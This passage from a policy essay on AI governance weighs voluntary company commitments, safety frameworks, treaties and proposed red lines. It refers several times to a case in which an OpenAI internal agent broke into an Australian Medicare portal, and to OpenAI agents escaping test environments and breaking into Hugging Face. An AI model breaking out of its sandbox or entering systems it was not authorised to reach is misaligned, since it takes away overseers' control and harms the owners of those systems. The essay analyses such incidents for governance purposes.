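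The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows why employees need support when they raise concerns. Engineers there objected to the software that cheated the tests and told their managers, but did not go to the authorities. They already knew something was wrong, so a clearer statement of values would have added little. A safe way to report the problem outside the company might have helped much more.

Most of these studies tested what individuals would do in imagined situations, so they are fairly relevant to a professional code like ACM's but much less relevant to whether a global code would influence a company's board or a government.

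### How companies scored on their White House promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each company up to the end of 2024.

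OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had had only five months, came last with 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it; 11 of the 16 scored zero on this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because each had an agreement that let a federal safety institute test its models.

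These scores partly measure openness. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got a full score for marking AI-generated images and sound, although many of them made no models that produce either. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements, partly because the commitments were vague.

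A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. Suppose one company was already doing 20 of the 30 scored actions before it signed and did 21 afterwards, while another went from 5 to 15. The first would score 70% and the second 50%, even though the second made ten times as many changes. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway.

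Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The association has published advice on meeting voluntary commitments, which may have helped. But its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also had more money and safety staff than most of the others. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues would need to know what each company changed because of its promise. They recommend that future commitments require companies to publish that information.

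### What came of the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found 12 frameworks that companies had published since the summit. This is some of the better evidence for premise 4, because the companies promised to produce a specific document by a specific date, and many did.

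The table shows how nine leading developers have done on both sets of promises. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts assessed the companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Score on White House commitments | Seoul framework | Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
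| Google | 77% | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Not a signatory | Signed but not published | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | D− |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Published | F |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | Signed but not published | F |

Five of the seven companies in the table that signed at Seoul have published a framework, and neither of the two that didn't sign has. The commitments may have caused this difference, but companies that already planned to write a framework were probably more willing to sign. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, eight months before the summit, so the commitments can't have prompted it.

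The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks company promises, reported shortly after the deadline that most signatories had not met every part of the promise. Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline. Mistral may have sent one privately to European regulators, since it has signed the EU's code of practice.

The published frameworks are also weak. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median.

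The frameworks were vaguest on the most important points. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, not what they did. A company with a vague framework might still be careful, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had kept its commitments.

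Companies therefore did better at publishing a document than at making it precise. This may be because anyone could see whether a company had published one, but a team of researchers had to make 780 separate judgements to show how little the companies had promised.

### What the Safety Index adds

The index covers what companies do as well as what they publish. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistle-blowing policy. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was of reasonable quality, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. xAI had published a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but had no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a decision about release.

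The index also gives reason to worry about internal models like the one in the Medicare portal case. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said those tests had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". Evidence collection for the index ended 16 days before one of OpenAI's internal models got into the portal.

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation, and its views affect the grades somewhat. Companies can gain credit for endorsing its call to prohibit superintelligence and for answering its survey, but a company could reasonably decline to do either and still be safe. The reviewers also relied mostly on what companies say about themselves, which they could not check. Still, a different weighting would probably not make Mistral or DeepSeek a leader, because both had published very little that anyone could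 assess.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Promises to publish documents are easy to keep. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic made a promise that could be very expensive to keep. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards required at each. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it promised to pause development and deployment.

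On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version without this commitment. The company mainly argued that stopping alone might do more harm than good. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

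The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on openness. It provides for published risk reports, outside reviews of those reports and a roadmap for safety work. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. The Safety Index's reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework, a B−, although one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

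People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

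The defenders seem to be right about the wording. But a promise that lapses when rivals don't follow it gives little protection under competitive pressure, when protection is most needed. According to the Safety Index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's explanation fits a stag hunt, though a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same explanation. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first.

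The episode therefore supports premise 1, that leaving care to each firm is not enough. It counts against premise 4 for any global code that, like Anthropic's old policy, has no outside body to enforce it. But if the companies mean what they say about a joint pause, a code with credible checks could work even though their separate promises failed.

### A rule that cost a company money

The Safety Index also reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is better evidence than any score, since the company gave up money to keep to a rule.

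But the rule was narrow. The index's reviewers criticised a reported link between Anthropic's model and a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians during the American campaign against Iran. Asked about one such strike, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Having a human make the final decision meets the wording of many ethical codes, but it means little if that person had as little time to judge as the aid workers who had five minutes per application.

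Other rules on military work did not last. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Each company had written its own ban, so it could remove the ban without consulting the others. A shared code would at least require the signatories to discuss such a change with each other, though they might all want it.

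### Why medicine is different

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has a more general explanation for results like these. AI ethics has borrowed the style of medical ethics, with a short list of principles that everybody can support. But medicine has four things that AI lacks, in his view:

- **A common aim.** Doctors put the patient first, whereas AI developers also answer to shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have had centuries to work out what good practice looks like.
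- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have routines that turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and consent procedures.
- **Accountability.** Courts and licensing bodies can punish doctors who break the rules.

Mittelstadt concludes that principles alone can't guarantee ethical AI, even if everyone agrees on them.

Scientists interviewed in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) mention some of the same differences. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist, points out that AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most. She still thinks an oath would be a step in the right direction. D'Agostino adds that people who work on AI come from fields as varied as agriculture, finance and the military, so they have less in common than doctors do.

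The article also reports that most medical schools no longer require graduates to recite the original Hippocratic oath. If medicine's standards have survived without it, licences and courts probably do more than the oath to maintain them. That supports Mittelstadt, but governments can also create licences and legal duties for AI developers, and researchers can develop better methods of testing. His argument is therefore strongest against a code without these supports. The lack of a common aim is harder to fix, because a law can forbid a company to put profit before safety in particular ways but can't easily make it care about safety.

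Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told D'Agostino that the analogy with medicine was "too impoverished" to guide AI research.

### Ethics washing

Some critics think codes can make things worse because companies use them for "ethics washing", adopting a code to look responsible and to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), an introduction to AI policy, reports that many organisations' internal guidance has served as an argument against binding law. Many organisations that proposed principles argued strongly for self-regulation.

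The critics have some good examples. In 2019, Google set up an AI ethics board and cancelled it less than two weeks later, after employees objected to one of its members. The Future of Life Institute also found a gap between what the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said about safety and how their companies did business and responded to proposed laws.

It is much harder to show that codes have delayed regulation, because that requires knowing what governments would have done without them. Companies would presumably have lobbied against strict laws anyway, and governments have other reasons to hesitate, such as fear of losing investment.

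But voluntary frameworks have also shaped legislation. GovAI describes policies like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators can more easily require something that several companies already do, because those companies can't plausibly say it is impossible. The companies that made the White House commitments also said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

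A code can delay a law or prepare the way for one. The effect probably depends a good deal on whether the code makes promises that a legislator can copy. California has turned a promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty, but a promise such as "We will act responsibly" is too vague to make into law.

### What helps a code work

Most codes have little enforcement behind them. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant examined more than 600 soft law programmes for AI, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). In 2021 they predicted that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future, as quoted in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The 2021 introduction to AI policy found a general lack of accountability in how organisations enforce such codes. Tidjon and Khomh collected 121 tools and measures for putting AI principles into practice, of which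 only 20 were laws or regulations, eight were standards and 26 were further guidelines.

A published code gives staff and outsiders something to compare a company's conduct with. Because Anthropic had published its original policy, journalists could report in February 2026 that the company had dropped its promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The Safety Index gives mixed support for this. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh and stopped answering the survey.

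Outside reviewers could check whether companies follow their own frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes several ways to do this. Suppose a company has promised to "restrict access to model weights". A reviewer could judge compliance with that wording directly, but two reviewers might easily disagree about how much restriction is enough. The company could instead first turn the promise into specific controls, such as a rule that two named people must approve every request. The reviewer would then check the access log for requests with only one approval. Financial auditors already test companies against specific controls in this way.

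There is little direct evidence yet on how well such reviews work for frontier AI. Among the codes examined so far, the best evidence on inspection comes from the UN, whose agencies have implemented most of the Joint Inspection Unit recommendations they accepted. AI companies might well be less cooperative because, unlike UN agencies, they are racing each other to release products. A larger test is coming soon. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

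California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models used internally, like the one in the Medicare portal case. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This addresses the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, which was that they had no penalty.

But fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In the earlier example of three labs, California could easily prove a breach if Lab A, with its limit of ten servers, released the model that broke into 30. It would struggle to prove one against Lab C, which promised only to stop at "a meaningful advantage". Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring every framework to include certain specific limits. A $1 million fine is also small for the largest developers, since a company with annual revenue of $100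 billion takes in that much about every five minutes.

**Purchasing rules.** None of the studies of company promises measured what happens when governments buy only from companies that follow a code. A government can also use its buying power to seek fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

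## One code, many codes or a treaty

Even if codes can change conduct, supporters of a single global code still have to defend premise 5, that one code works better than the alternatives. Some opponents prefer many codes, others want binding law, and the American government rejects global rules altogether.

### The case for one code

António Guterres argued in Geneva in July 2026 that when countries agree on how to test AI and who is responsible for it, "safety travels with the technology". Otherwise, he said, "a patchwork of incompatible rules" raises costs and protects no one (Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026)).

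Environmental law shows how separate sets of rules can clash, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp explain in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare it but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to amend the treaty. AI codes could clash in the same way if, for example, a privacy code required developers to delete an agent's records after 30 days while a safety code required them to keep the records for a year. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, up to 54 days after it happened, so the privacy rule might have destroyed the evidence.

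A single code would also make it harder to seek out the laxest rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, developing countries wanted to deal with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development body, but rich countries moved it over their protests to a different UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to Cihon and colleagues, the United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind, so a choice of forums tends to favour the powerful.

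The argument about fairness is probably the strongest. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a UN advisory body, compared seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South and making up about 60% of the UN's members, belonged to none. The sample excluded UNESCO's Recommendation, which those countries have endorsed, but included most of the early work on frontier AI.

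Having many forums also takes up more of officials' time. If seven initiatives each hold four meetings a year, and each meeting takes an official five days including travel, attending them all takes 140 working days a year. A large foreign ministry can spare the staff, but a small one might have nobody left to read the drafts.

### The case for many codes

The UN's own agencies have argued for a more dispersed approach. The Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) concludes that no single institutional model fits all uses of AI, and recommends continuing with a network of bodies. The agencies had an interest in that conclusion, because a network keeps all of them involved, but their reasons are sensible. Hospital and aviation regulators need different rules, and treaties take much longer to write than AI systems take to build.

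Having many codes also lets people compare results. If Europe requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and another country allows 15, researchers can find out whether the shorter deadline produces faster warnings or just worse reports.

Mistakes are also easier to correct when there are several codes. If governments had made UNESCO's 2021 text the only global code, the main official advice on making AI safe would be to improve access to good training data. Instead, the European code of practice could be written afresh four years later, with more powerful models in mind.

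Finally, a single code makes lobbying easier, because a company that wants a weaker rule has to persuade only one committee instead of several.

### When a central body helps

Cihon, Maas and Kemp tested these arguments against the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They asked whether governments should put AI policy under one global institution and identified seven relevant considerations.

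| Consideration | Favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The WTO is so influential that drafters of environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might conflict with its rules |
| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements each have their own meetings and reports |
| Speed | Many bodies | In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months; from 1986, 125 parties took 91 months |
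| Ability to survive mistakes | Many bodies | Companies had undue influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic |
| Strict rules or wide membership | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Shopping for forums | Either | Frustrated campaigners got a landmine ban by moving to a new forum, but rich countries used the same tactic on intellectual property |
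| Coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements grew together into the WTO, but this took decades |

The problem in the row on strict rules is the most serious for a global code. Cihon and colleagues think a central body will probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. UNESCO chose wide membership. Cihon and colleagues suggest starting with the most important members and adding others later, which would suit a code for frontier developers.

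They don't firmly favor either side. A well-designed institution for a coherent set of issues could be valuable, but a bad one that governments can't replace might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In 2020 they recommended waiting and asking whether the existing bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies work together, and whether they fill gaps without being told to.

Six years later, the answers are mixed. The main codes rarely contradict one another outright, but they often define the same word differently. Drafters cooperate a good deal. ISO and IEC, for example, adopted the IEEE's design standard. The codes do worse at avoiding gaps, and none of those examined so far gave OpenAI a deadline for telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

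This analysis relies on chosen examples, so it can't show how often central bodies succeed. It is also about institutions, and a code doesn't need one behind it. A code without an institution would cost little and be hard for lobbyists to capture, but it would lack the power that made the WTO effective.

### Whether a company must obey every code or only one

The dispute over capture depends on a detail that both sides tend to leave out. Suppose each body writing a code has a 20% chance of giving in to lobbyists and adopting a lax rule. With one global code, the chance of a lax rule is 20%.

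With five independent codes, the risk of careless behaviour depends on whether companies can choose between them. If a company has to obey all five, the strictest rule applies, so it could behave carelessly only if all five bodies gave in. The chance of that is about one in 3,000. But if it can pick the code it likes best, only one body has to give in, and the chance that at least one of the five does rises to 67%.

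Most voluntary codes let companies choose. Meta stayed out of the European code, and xAI signed only one chapter. By contrast, a company that sells in both Europe and California has to obey the laws of both. Many binding laws could therefore be safer than one global code, though many voluntary codes could easily be worse. But if a company uses a model only internally and doesn't sell it anywhere, the main law that applies may be that of the company's home country.

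### The Council of Europe's treaty

People who want binding law can already cite a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

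The Council of Europe's AI treaty doesn't bind anyone yet. Countries normally have to ratify a treaty after signing it, and this one needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from members of the Council. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU isn't a member of the Council, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. The treaty will enter into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. If that comes in December, it will take effect in April 2027.

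The treaty also lets governments choose whether to apply its principles to private companies directly or deal with the risks in some other suitable way. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", and the European Union will rely mainly on its AI Act. The treaty may therefore change very little for a company that already complies with the Act.

The treaty would not have helped much in the Medicare portal case either, because it generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Australia could argue that breaking into a health agency's server meets that condition, but the argument would be difficult because the agent apparently didn't reach any personal data. The United States signed the treaty under President Biden, but the current administration's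 statements on global governance make ratification very unlikely. China took no part in the negotiations.

### A few firm prohibitions

Other supporters of binding law want something much shorter. Two non-profits, the French safety group CeSIA and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban specific uses of AI and specific behaviours by AI systems, and to have robust enforcement in place by then. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee proposed the broad five-principle code in 2018, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, although it never published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

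The organisers don't insist on particular red lines but give examples. One would bar anyone from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others would bar developers from building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or systems that nobody can shut down immediately if humans lose control of them.

The organisers' best argument is that rival governments can agree on disasters they all want to avoid, even if they disagree about privacy or fairness. In 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must control decisions about nuclear weapons. A short list of prohibitions would also avoid most of the trouble UNESCO had with vague values, although the organisers' example on mass surveillance leaves the same term undefined as UNESCO's text does.

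Red lines would miss many smaller incidents. The agent in the Medicare portal case probably didn't cross any of the red lines the organisers give as examples. Their example on cyberattacks covers the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, but OpenAI had not released this agent, and the portal published statistics. Red lines would still need ordinary rules alongside them, such as rules on monitoring and reporting.

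The organisers cite past arms treaties as evidence that such agreements are possible. The record of those treaties also suggests that an agreement needs inspections as well as legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while running an enormous secret weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The organisers want an AI treaty with its own verification body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

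They also cite the treaty banning landmines, which many countries joined without the largest military powers. That model would work badly for AI. A landmine ban protects people in the countries that join, even if other countries keep their mines, but a ban on dangerous frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on any enforceable red lines. The organisers hoped, more modestly, that some states would start negotiating a treaty by the end of the year. The Paris Call, which comes closest to a coalition of willing states, sets no shared limits.

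### The American case against global rules

"We totally reject global governance of AI", the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He gave several reasons in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026):

- People in different places have different needs, so AI governance should be local and specific to each use.
- Central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that governments will use AI for tyranny.
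- A focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.
- International efforts are either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of national self-determination.

He also warned that fear could hold back AI as it did nuclear power. He thinks the world did itself great harm by abandoning nuclear power for decades.

The worry that a code would favor established companies is reasonable. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion, but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. A code for every kind of AI could therefore do real damage to start-ups. Limiting the code to frontier developers would avoid most of that damage, because few start-ups can afford to train frontier models.

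The worry about tyranny is also stronger than supporters of global rules usually admit. At the UN, Russia and Iran have the same vote as Norway and Ghana, and a global body with power over AI companies could use that power to censor them. This is a good reason to keep a code's scope narrow, but a weaker objection to a duty to report break-ins, which would be hard to use for censorship.

Kratsios's point about symbolism is a blunter version of what Cihon and his colleagues found about wide membership and strict rules. But Kratsios's claim that governance should be local doesn't fit the Medicare portal case, where a foreign company made the important decisions.

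Other American officials have taken the same position. In June the State Department presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which asks governments to treat AI mainly as a source of growth, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI but will watch the technology closely through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He repeated his opposition at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November and said that AI had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)).

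The administration therefore objects more to foreign authority over American companies than to oversight in general. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the United States may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation, since it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. If so, that is one of the better arguments for a code over a treaty. The United States might sign a code because it could ignore it, though its signature would mean less for the same reason.

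### China's proposals

China's government presents itself as the supporter of global rules. It doesn't oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

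Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and its main result so far is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organisation will be based there and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

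Xi described the organisation as an answer to the call of the global South. Guterres attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. He said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology and that every nation needed a say (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). For some of the 118 countries outside the earlier initiatives, this may be the first international AI body to invite them to help found it.

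The organisation's status is still uncertain. Xinhua calls the 29 countries founding members, but an agreement like this normally needs ratification, and none seems to have been announced by early December. The organisation's published aims are about as general as UNESCO's values. It may be useful mainly for training and technology in poorer countries. It could also become one more forum for governments to choose from, which is the problem that supporters of a single code want to solve.

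China's support for oversight also has limits. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It thinks the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. On this view, neither country can currently accept an enforceable agreement, even though their leaders talk about AI very differently.

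### What the UN did in 2026

On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known. He said the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice, Catholic World News reported. He is right that another list of values would add little. But institutions also need rules specific enough to apply, and those are still scarce.

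The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of the UN's two institutions for AI, is supposed to give all countries the same evidence. In June the panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. It has since published a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. A poor country without its own AI safety institute can use such work for free.

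The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion among governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and will meet again in New York in May 2027. In Geneva, Guterres proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test any AI system that children can use and submit to independent oversight, but the Dialogue can't require any company to do this.

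On 23 September the Security Council, which can make binding decisions, held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Because the United States has a veto on the Council, his warning makes a binding decision very unlikely for now.

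In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks with "independent, credible oversight", Xinhua reported. The next day, he told the Security Council that he wants common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for checking risks, and accountability for the companies, as in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

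A year is very little time, given that UNESCO needed two years for a non-binding text. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to persuade governments to meet his deadline.

A vote on 25 November showed how hard that may be. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft dealt only with civilian AI in development and supported the panel and the Dialogue. But the European Union thought it would influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada said its objections were mainly procedural (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

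### From guideline to treaty in five months

Soft law has sometimes become binding very quickly. The most useful precedent for AI is probably a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents.

In January 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on what countries should report when radioactive material might cross a border. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

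Government experts met in Vienna that summer and used the guidelines as the basis for a treaty. The IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. A country that has such an accident must "forthwith" notify any country that may be affected, and tell it what happened, where and when. The Soviet Union, China and the United States had joined by the end of 1988.

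This was possible because the drafters already had a text and the accident had given every government in Europe a reason to want a treaty. Reporting also required little of governments and revealed few secrets. Only three countries had to join for the treaty to enter into force, so reluctant governments could not delay it.

However, the treaty has no penalties, sets no deadline more precise than "forthwith", and does nothing to prevent accidents. Governments agreed to this easier duty in five months, but took eight years, until 1994, to adopt a treaty on running nuclear power stations safely. That treaty relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

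UNESCO's Recommendation opposes social scoring, and the EU's AI Act prohibits some forms of it, but this soft law could not have prompted the EU's ban. The European Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation.

### What a treaty on AI incidents would need

A duty to report AI incidents could follow the nuclear example. The Hiroshima code and the Paris Call already mention sharing information about incidents, and the European code has deadlines that drafters could copy. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States and China have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents, so reporting may be one of the few subjects they can cooperate on.

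A treaty binds governments, so each country would also need a law requiring its companies to report. If a company had five days to tell its own government about a break-in, and that government had two more days to tell the country affected, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 19 August, since OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. That is 22 days before the company's email.

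The political conditions are less favourable than in 1986. The Medicare breach did little direct harm, and the American government has so far treated such incidents as a reason to monitor AI companies at home. A much worse incident might change this approach, but waiting for one is a bad plan. Governments could prepare as the IAEA did, by writing a detailed voluntary text now and practising with it. As preparation, a code is useful even to people who think only a treaty will work.

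A treaty limiting what developers may build would be much harder to agree on, because inspectors would have to check compliance without seeing the secrets that China and the companies want to protect. They could test a model through the kind of connection customers use, without handling its weights. That would work reasonably well for models on sale, but inspectors couldn't test an internal model, like the one that got into the portal, unless they knew it existed.
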